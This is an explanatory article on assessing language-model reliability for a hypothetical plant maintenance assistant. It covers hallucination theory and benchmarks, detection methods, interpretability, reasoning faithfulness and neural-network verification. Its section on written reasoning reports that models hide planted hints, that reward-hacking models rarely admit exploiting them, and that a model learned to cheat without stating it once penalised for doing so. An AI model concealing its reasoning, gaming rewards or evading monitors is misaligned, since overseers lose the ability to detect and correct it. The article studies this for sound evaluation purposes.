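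A question asking for a birthday in a fixed format has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and δ is 0.02, the model's error rate is at least 2 × 0.20 − 2/364 − 0.02, or about 37%.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Training on next-word prediction pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by rescaling those probabilities. The theorem is therefore most informative about base models, which have had this training but no later fine-tuning.

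### The floor set by facts that appear once

A model can learn spelling because its patterns recur throughout the training text, but it can't work out a person's birthday that it has not seen. To estimate how much a model has not seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. For example, if an engineer reads 1,000 maintenance notes at random and 200 of them describe a fault that appears in none of the others, then roughly 20% of further notes will probably describe a fault new to the engineer.

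The same share sets a floor for the model. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem is weaker than this popular version of it, because it subtracts several terms:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 / wrong responses − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero and 20% of the facts are seen once, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples. The minimum rises to 18% for 100 million, but for 10,000 the third term alone is 0.90 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Counting the one-off entries in a small plant archive therefore does not give a proven minimum error rate.

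For large N, the floor is also close to the best achievable rate, because the theorem includes a method that nearly reaches it. Models seldom get country capitals wrong, which is consistent with the theorem because capitals appear many times in the training text. References to books and articles fit less well, because models have often invented them even though other texts usually mention a publication several times. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

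The theorem's lower bound applies to facts recalled from training. The hypothetical maintenance assistant receives the record in its prompt, so an assessor can infer little from the theorem about how often the assistant will misreport that record. The theorem becomes relevant when the record has a gap and the assistant fills it from what it learned in training.

### Grading that rewards guessing

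Developers fine-tune base models partly to reduce false statements, with some success. The peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the remaining problem largely to how people grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

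On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let a correct answer score 1, "I don't know" score 0 and a wrong answer score −L. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

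p − (1 − p) × L

Answering pays only if this is above zero, which means p > L / (1 + L). To make the break-even point equal to a chosen confidence t, the tester solves t = L / (1 + L) and gets

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile once confidence exceeds 67%.

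| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

A plant could set its threshold from the consequences of correct and false statements. Suppose a correct summary line saves an engineer 10 minutes, and a false one loses 990 minutes on average, counting repeated work and added risk. The penalty is then 99, and the assistant should include a line only when its confidence is at least 99%. Converting a safety risk to minutes is crude, but the example shows that a test with a penalty of 1 is far too lenient for this use.

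Kalai and colleagues also want testers to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this on four leading models of late 2025, which declined more questions as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

This part of the argument has weaker support than the theorems. The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a developer from adopting one particular safeguard, but not that developers would train more cautious models if the benchmarks changed. Developers, including OpenAI, where most of the authors worked, can already train for caution whatever the leaderboards reward. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, but a plant can include one in the standing instructions it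 writes for the assistant.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) is the best-known proof that language models hallucinate, but it applies only to calibrated models. A model could avoid errors by giving up calibration. The theorem therefore does not support the claim, which a supplier may make to the assessor, that mathematicians have proved all language models hallucinate.

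The original setting also differs considerably from how an assistant is used. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper that uses the same framework, spells out its assumptions. There are no prompts, and a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it can produce any statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one, and a falsehood copied from Wikipedia counts as a fact. The model counts as hallucinating if the probability of such a statement is above zero, so the definition doesn't distinguish between one hallucinated sentence in ten and one in a billion.

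Other proofs rest on different assumptions. One family of results shows that a model which generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This is a dilemma for a general chatbot, but a maintenance assistant doesn't need the full range, so a plant should accept less variety to avoid invalid statements. Xu and colleagues argued from computability in 2024 that every model gets some tasks wrong, but their definition counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including declining to answer.

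The 2025 preprint gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also denies that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain, but adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. In practice, a program that declines nearly every question is safe but useless, so the assessor needs to know how many false statements remain at a level of abstention the staff will tolerate.

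In retrieval, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read the information instead of recalling it. Several studies have shown that this reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues warn that it is not a complete solution. If the search finds nothing useful, training under accuracy scoring still rewards guessing. The search can also return the record for valve V-212 when the user asked about V-221, and a faithful summary of the wrong record looks correct.

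Developers can narrow the task further by allowing the assistant only to copy passages from the record word for word, and using ordinary code to check that each passage occurs there. The assistant then cannot invent a valve test, but it can still choose the wrong passage or leave out an important one. These remaining hazards are fewer and easier to test. An assessor should not accept an unmeasured rate of false statements on the grounds that every model makes them.

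### How to measure the rate

**Separate the document from the world.** The literature mixes these up. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses one word for output that is factually incorrect, unsupported or unfaithful to its context, and Li and colleagues put factual errors and additions to a supplied text in separate categories of a much longer list. For the invented assistant, the tester can sort statements like this:

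| | True of the plant | False of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the record | "Tested on 3 May", as recorded and as happened | "Tested on 3 May", copied from a mistaken entry |
| Not supported by the record | "Tested on 3 May", a lucky addition | "Tested on 3 May", when no test took place |

The bottom row measures unfaithfulness, and the right-hand column measures falsehood. The tester should count both because they have different remedies. A better model won't correct a mistaken entry in the archive, and even after the archive is corrected, a model can still add statements that aren't in it.

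The tester needs a sample drawn from the real task, with records of the kind the staff will submit, including long ones and ones with missing entries. Some questions should have no answer in the record, because otherwise the tester can't check whether the assistant reports missing information.

The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per statement or per summary. If 1% of statements lack support and a summary contains 20 statements, the chance that it includes at least one unsupported statement is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, assuming that errors are independent. A supplier will prefer to quote the 1%. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 statement in 1,000 lacks support takes about 3,000 checked statements without a failure. These statements should come from many different records, because one badly scanned page can cause errors throughout its summary.

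Evaluators should report the rates of correct, wrong and declined answers together, because any one of them is easy to improve by making the others worse. For summaries, the assistant rarely declines outright, so the share of important entries it leaves out should replace the rate of declined answers.

**Check the grader.** Another language model often does the marking, because people are slow and expensive. Suppose 2% of statements lack support, and the grader flags 90% of those but also flags 3% of the good ones. It reports a rate of 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.7%, and more than half of its flags are false alarms. The tester can recover the true rate if people have measured both grader errors on a sample:

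(reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.047 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 0.02

That correction becomes useless when the true fabrication rate is far below the false-alarm rate, as it should be for a safety use. People then have to review each flag, and also read some unflagged statements to look for missed fabrications.

Reference answers need checking too. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) corrected wrong ones in the original SimpleQA and improved the instructions for the automatic grader.

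In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) call for every score to be reported with a confidence interval, a check for test questions leaked into the training data, and the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Some tests compare the probabilities of given answers without generating any text. These tests take little compute and are repeatable, but the same model can score differently when it has to write, and only generated text can contain a fabricated sentence. The tester should therefore test the whole assistant, with its real instructions and search tool, and repeat the test after any of them changes.

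### What recent models score, and why the rates differ

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have a single correct answer. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned version with 1,000 questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test from the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. All three test what a model remembers. In AA-Omniscience, the model has no tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

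The firm's index subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which is the scoring rule above with a penalty of 1. Its "hallucination rate" is something else:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all answers that were not fully correct

The table below compares the two tests by their wrong answers. The SimpleQA results come from the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, and wrong answers are calculated as accuracy minus the score at penalty 1. For AA-Omniscience, wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and either the hallucination rate or the index. The GPT-5.5 figures are second-hand, from the website Live in the Future, which reports a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten.

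| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate as defined above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| SimpleQA: GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| SimpleQA: Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| SimpleQA: Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |
| AA-Omniscience: Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| AA-Omniscience: Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
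| AA-Omniscience: GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| AA-Omniscience: Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| AA-Omniscience: GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | up to 39% | at least 4% | nearly 90% |

Rounding could shift some of the calculated rates by a few points, but Gemini 3 Pro still has the highest hallucination rate of the four models on SimpleQA, despite giving the fewest wrong answers. It answered nearly every question, so nearly every question it couldn't get right became a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 likewise has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers. Headlines about a model that is wrong nine times out of ten misread the hallucination rate, which excludes correct answers.

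A single run can therefore yield several plausible hallucination rates, depending on the denominator. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 44% of all SimpleQA questions, 47% of those it answered, and 86% of those it either got wrong or didn't answer. An assessor should check a hallucination rate's denominator before comparing the rate with any other.

Question difficulty also explains much of the variation. Test designers remove questions that are easy for models, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept only questions that were still hard for models, although every answer had to be in Wikipedia. A 40% error rate on questions chosen this way doesn't mean that 40% of everyday answers are wrong.

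Studies also differ in what they count as a fabrication. *HalluLens* (2025) classes SimpleQA as a test of factuality because it compares answers with the facts. According to Jackson and colleagues, HalluLens instead looks for contradictions of the input or the training data. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources, only five of which had tested anything, and did not combine their numbers, partly because definitions and outcome measures varied so much.

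The choice of models to write and grade a test can affect its results. Jackson and colleagues chose a Google model as their grader because it agreed best with human marking, and used GPT-5 to write and filter the questions. They acknowledge that the questions' wording might favour OpenAI's models. Their grading instructions also include a harsh example, which counts "1.5" as wrong because the software version was "1.5.0".

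Rankings change with the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall index when the test was launched, but Grok 4 led in health and in science and engineering. Larger models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently hallucinate less. For the maintenance assistant, these tests are useful mainly for eliminating models that rarely say they don't know. They provide little evidence of how faithfully a model summarises a record it is given, and the SimpleQA paper left open whether accurate short answers predict accurate long ones.

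### Semantic entropy and the errors it misses

A plant also needs some warning of fabricated statements in daily use, when no reference answer exists. One approach is to ask the model the same question several times, because a model that is guessing will often give different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday.

Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal turned this into a measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). A program samples several answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "3 May" and "the third of May" count as one. The program then calculates

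semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is each group's share of the answers. If ten answers all mean the same, the entropy is 0. If they split 5, 3 and 2, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is ln 10, or 2.30. Grouping by meaning is the main improvement on older methods, which mistook a change of wording for uncertainty. Across the models and question sets in the study, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for separating wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping. For longer texts, the method splits the text into claims and asks questions about each.

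An AUC of 0.79 is useful for deciding what to check first, but it is too low to justify releasing safety information on the detector's result alone. Sampling ten answers also takes roughly ten times as much computation as sampling one. Some of the same researchers later trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate semantic entropy from a network's internal activity during a single answer. This takes much less computation, but a probe that learns to predict disagreement between answers will also miss the errors that disagreement doesn't reveal.

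Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of the same idea on newer models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained.

| Model | Wrong, without and with the check | Correct, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 71% → 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% |
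| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 37% → 34% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. That model had already declined many questions, so most of its remaining errors may have been ones it repeats. The check may also have missed some errors because the model misjudged whether its answers agreed.

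The basic weakness of all these methods is that they can miss a false answer if the model repeats it. If a model picks evenly among ten false dates, two answers agree only 10% of the time. If it gives the same false date 95% of the time, two answers agree at least 90% of the time, and the detector classifies the answer as confident. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this and aimed their method at arbitrary errors, not those a model has learned consistently.

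For the hypothetical assistant, consistent errors may well be more dangerous than inconsistent ones. If it misreads the "S" on the plant's redesigned forms, it will do so every time, so the entropy will be zero. Asking the model to explain its answer may not help either, because its stated reasoning can differ from what drove the answer. Comparing summaries with the record is a better test because it can catch an unsupported statement however often the model repeats it. But this test also fails if the checking program misreads the "S" in the same way.

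### Whisper's invented sentences

Whisper, a speech-recognition system from OpenAI, is an example of a deployed model that can fabricate text. It is a transformer that predicts text from a recording, so when the speaker pauses, it can add words that nobody said.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested Whisper in spring 2023 on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these fabrications, 38% were explicitly harmful, for example by adding violence or making false claims about people. Fabrications were more common for speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do, and an average error rate over all speakers would not have shown this difference.

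The researchers transcribed each recording twice, used differences between the transcripts to identify possible inventions, and then listened to the audio. Like semantic entropy, this method detects only inventions that vary between runs, so it would have missed any that appeared identically in both. The 1% is therefore better read as a minimum for those recordings. It is also dated, because most of the inventions had disappeared when the researchers retried the affected recordings in December 2023, although that retest couldn't reveal new ones in other recordings.

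Barański and colleagues reported in 2025 that Whisper transcribes many sounds without speech as the same few phrases. This repetition makes the phrases easy to filter out with a list but hard to detect by comparing two runs. In the same year, *Calm-Whisper* traced more than 75% of the fabrications on a set of city noises to 3 of the 20 attention heads (parallel attention calculations) in the part of the network that writes the text. Retraining those three heads on recordings without speech cut such fabrications by more than 80% and barely affected accuracy on ordinary speech.

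Neither study gives a fabrication rate for a control room or a hospital ward, where speech, alarms and silence alternate. Word error rate, the usual accuracy measure for transcription, is not a substitute, because ten invented words in a 10,000-word transcript raise it by only 0.1 percentage points. Plant operators who want to dictate maintenance notes should test the exact model version they would use on their own recordings, with long pauses and machine noise left in, and count invented sentences separately from misheard words.

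## Judging what can be known about the model's internal reasoning

A measured fabrication rate applies to the kinds of input tested. It doesn't show why the model fabricates, so it is a poor guide to untested kinds of input. Suppliers often fill this gap with an explanation, such as a heatmap over an image, a diagram of internal features, or a paragraph of reasons written by the model. The assessor needs to know whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on untested inputs or only makes an output look reasonable.

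A simple experiment can test whether a supplier's explanations contain real information about the network. Suppose two groups of engineers look at new pictures and guess whether an obstacle detector will find the obstacle in each. One group has first studied the supplier's explanations for similar pictures. If that group guesses right 90% of the time and the other 70%, the explanations contain real information. If the scores are 71% and 70%, they contain almost none. The pictures should include as many misses as hits, because with a detector that finds 99% of obstacles, anyone could score 99% by always guessing "found". Most published tests of explanation methods are less demanding, and some popular methods have still failed them.

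### Saliency maps and the randomisation checks

A saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered most to a network's output. The basic version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for "person" would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Other versions modify this calculation:

- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one.
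- Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.
- Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two checks for saliency methods. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change. In the second, they trained the same architecture on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

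The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random, so its map couldn't have been showing what the network had learned. Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. The pattern of positive and negative values in their maps changed almost at once, but the outline of the bird was still visible.

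A two-pixel example shows why the outline of the input can remain in a saliency map after the network's weights are randomized. A network multiplies the pixels by weights of 3 and 2 and adds the results. The left pixel is black (0) and the right one is bright (10), so gradient × input gives (0, 20). With random weights of −1 and 4, it gives (0, 40). Both maps highlight the bright pixel because multiplying by the input copies the picture into the map. The plain gradient, which here is just the weights, changes from (3, 2) to (−1, 4). Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which requires no training, produces images much like some saliency maps.

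Later work suggests that these methods may not fail in every setting. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight check depend on the task. When a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how the experimenter randomises the weights. An assessor should therefore ask for the checks to be run on the kind of network and task under assessment. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) shows how to run both checks on detectors, which are closer to the railway example than a classifier that names one bird.

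A saliency map shows only where in a picture the network is sensitive, not how the network would respond if the person in the picture crouched. The developer can test whether the highlighted area matters by covering it and, separately, covering a random area of the same size. If covering the highlighted area removes the detection in 80 of 100 pictures and covering the random area does so in 10, the highlighted area contains something the network uses. Maps are most useful for exposing faults. If a map highlights a trackside sign instead of the person, that suggests the network relies on the sign as a shortcut, but a map that highlights the person doesn't rule out a shortcut.

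### The dispute over attention

Experiments by Jain and colleagues are the main evidence against treating a transformer's attention weights as a measure of how much each token counted. In these experiments, very different weights left the prediction almost unchanged. Mondal and Jagtap add that the weights often did not match gradient-based measures of importance.

Different weights can give the same result. For example, if the values for "pump" and "valve" are both 5, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 5, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

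Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in 2019 that Jain and colleagues had altered the attention weights for one text at a time, without showing that a trained network would learn such weights. They also argued that a decision can have more than one valid explanation. Both points are fair, and they justify still using attention for debugging. But if several incompatible explanations fit one output, an assessor can't use any of them to predict the next output.

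Attention weights are harder to interpret in later layers, where each token is already a mixture of others, so a high weight on "pump" may mostly reflect other tokens. Attention rollout corrects for this by multiplying the weights along each path. If the last token takes 0.8 of its content from a middle token, which took 0.5 of its own from "pump", that path contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Mondal and Jagtap report that rollout agrees better with the model's predictions than raw attention does. In image transformers, though, it can highlight both dogs in a picture when the prediction concerns only one. A newer method by Chefer and colleagues, which also follows the connections that bypass attention, picks out the right dog. Even with this clearer result, the method still needs the checks that guided backpropagation failed.

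### Subgraphs as explanations for graph networks

An explanation of a graph network's prediction is usually a small part of the graph. The best-known method, GNNExplainer (2019), gives each link a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers until a few links alone nearly reproduce the original prediction.

Suppose a network gives a 0.9 probability that a set of points will fail, and the explanation consists of four links. The developer should run the network on those four links alone, and again on everything except them. If the results are 0.88 and 0.85, the four links are enough for the prediction but not necessary, because other links carry the same information. An engineer who repaired only the equipment behind those four links would probably still see the warning.

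Researchers often test these explanation methods on artificial graphs. They attach a known pattern, such as five nodes in the shape of a house, and check whether the explanation recovers it. Faber and colleagues objected in 2021 that a network may need only part of the house, or may use a different clue, so an explanation that misses the house could still describe the network correctly. Saliency research has the same problem, since nobody has a correct saliency map to compare with.

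### Features and circuits in transformers

Looking at single neurons inside a language model explains little, because one neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that rewrites a layer's activity in more readable terms:

activity ≈ sum of (strength × direction)

Each direction is called a feature. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

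In March 2025 Anthropic used a related technique, circuit tracing, on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from features, and traced how the features influenced one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a highlighted word, because the explanation predicted the result of an experiment.

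In one circuit directly relevant to hallucination, a default pathway led the model towards declining to answer, but features for familiar names suppressed that pathway. The model could therefore fabricate an answer when a name was familiar but the requested fact wasn't. If something similar happens with equipment numbers, the fictional maintenance assistant might be more likely to invent a test for a valve that appears throughout the archive than for one that doesn't appear at all. This is only a hypothesis, but the plant could test it with little effort.

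The method does not give a general account of the model. Anthropic's researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute left some of the network's activity unexplained, and the tracing took the attention patterns as given, so it couldn't show why the model attended to one word over another. Each diagram covers only one prompt, and skilled people need time to interpret it.

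Sparse autoencoders have had more discouraging results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that autoencoder features were worse than a simple linear classifier at detecting harmful requests, especially in unfamiliar kinds of data, and gave this line of work a lower priority. In the same year, Heap and colleagues applied a version of the randomisation check by training autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The features scored about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as those from trained transformers. A list of sensibly named features is therefore no evidence that anyone understands the model. This criticism does not apply to the Dallas experiment, because it tested the effect on the output.

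### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is the easiest explanation to read, but it can misdescribe how the model reached its answer in ways that are hard to notice. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. The circuit they traced inside the model instead combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

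To measure how common this is, researchers plant a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question once as normal and once with a clue to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint:

acknowledgement rate = answers changed by the hint and mentioning it / all answers changed by the hint

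Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the design on 12 open-weight models. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that the model has disclosed the hint. Chen and colleagues also found that models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

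Young used 498 questions, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those that contained a hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. Across all models, the rate was 53.9% when the hint was a user's opinion and 35.5% for the type Young calls consistency hints.

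These percentages are less precise than they look, because someone has to decide whether a passage really acknowledges the hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in the form of a user's opinion, some classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A difference of a few points is therefore not a sound basis for ranking two models.

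Keyword searches found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and seldom describe how the model reached them. Either way, a plant that stores only the assistant's summaries would lose most of the acknowledgements, so it should keep the reasoning too.

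The problem also occurs without an artificial, planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers and supporting each answer with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length did better, but not perfectly.

Another test alters the model's written reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers cut this reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the model sometimes still reached the right answer. In those cases the written reasoning can't have been the whole cause of the answer. The same paper cites an important objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that all these tests compare outputs and none of them observes the internal calculation.

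A model's written reasoning can help reveal bad behaviour even if it is incomplete. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a reader of the reasoning can predict or detect such behaviour. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that most of the leading models it tested were fairly monitorable, that longer reasoning generally helped, and that reinforcement learning at the scales it examined had not noticeably reduced monitorability. A change in training could remove this property. Earlier in 2025 OpenAI had penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, and the model learned to cheat without writing it down. An assessor should ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning, and should test monitorability again for every new version.

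The plant can run its own hint experiment. Its staff could take 400 maintenance records that contain no valve test and add a note to each saying that a supervisor believes the valve passed. If 60 summaries now report a pass and the reasoning mentions the note in 36 of them, a reader would have no warning in the other 24. Those 24 cases matter more than the 60% acknowledgement rate. All 60 changed summaries also matter more than that rate, because a dependable assistant would have reported the missing test.

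### Adversarial inputs and local robustness

Unlike the methods so far, which are meant to explain a network, formal verification is meant to prove a limit on its outputs. This can work even if nobody understands the weights. Much of this work began with adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network fail.

Small changes can have large effects because they add up. Suppose a network scores a picture by multiplying 150,528 pixel values by weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, and nobody may change one by more than 1/255, a single step of brightness. Random changes of that size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.015. Changes that all push the same way move it by

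150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

This is nearly 400 times as much. It also explains why a test with random noise can make a network look much more stable than it is.

Adversarial tests overstate the danger from weather because they search for the changes most likely to make a network fail, while the changes caused by fog and rain are not chosen that way. The tests are still relevant to safety because a person might tamper with a sign or a camera, and because an adversarial input that closely resembles an ordinary picture disproves the assumption that similar pictures get similar responses.

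Local robustness is the property that no such input exists close to a given picture. A network is locally robust at picture x, within a distance ε, if it gives the same label to every picture x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

No test programme can try all these pictures. A verification tool covers them together by calculating with ranges of numbers.

### A proof with intervals

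Take an invented network with two inputs, the brightness of a post (a) and of the ground behind it (b). It calculates

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 0.5)

z = 2h₁ + h₂

and reports an obstacle if z is at least 0.4. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, z is 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9, so it reports one. The developer wants to prove that it still does so if each brightness changes by up to 0.1. Then a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and b between 0.3 and 0.5.

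The lowest value of a − b is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so h₁ is at least 0. The lowest value of a + b − 0.5 is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.3, so h₂ is at least 0.3. Together, these bounds guarantee only that z is at least 0.3, which is too low for a proof.

The bound is too pessimistic because it uses b = 0.5 in one line and b = 0.3 in the other, and b can't be both. Splitting the range of b in two reduces this error:

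| Range of b | Lowest h₁ | Lowest h₂ | Guaranteed z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both halves reach 0.4, so the property holds for every combination of brightness values in the range. The best current tools use tighter bounds than plain intervals and also split a problem whenever the bounds are too loose, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

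### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The classic success in proving properties of neural networks involved a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype recommended turns using 45 small networks, each with five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. One property to prove was, roughly, that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if another aircraft is distant and much slower.

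*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that could check such statements for networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The tool turns the network into linear equations, adds a constraint for each max(0, …) step, and searches for an input that makes the statement false. If no such input exists, the statement is proved. If the tool finds one, engineers can examine the failure.

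Each max(0, …) step has two cases, depending on whether its input is negative. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that handling these cases one by one makes the search grow exponentially. For example, 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex therefore lets some constraints fail temporarily, repairs them as it goes, and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), much of this splitting turns out to be unnecessary. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound and complete, meaning it never proves a false statement and, given enough time, always reaches an answer.

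The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have now settled all 186 ACAS Xu statements, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47, with a time limit of about two minutes per statement. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds for many of the proofs.

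Its results on other networks varied widely:

| Networks | Number of weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign CNNs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CNNs for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
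| VGG-16, a large image CNN | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that tools can prove statements about a network of 138 million weights, but not that they can verify any network of that size. The test had only 18 questions, and some allowed a change to just one pixel. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their questions were left unresolved, partly because attention involves more complicated arithmetic than a CNN. The transformers' designers had already cut the number of layers and attention heads to make verification possible.

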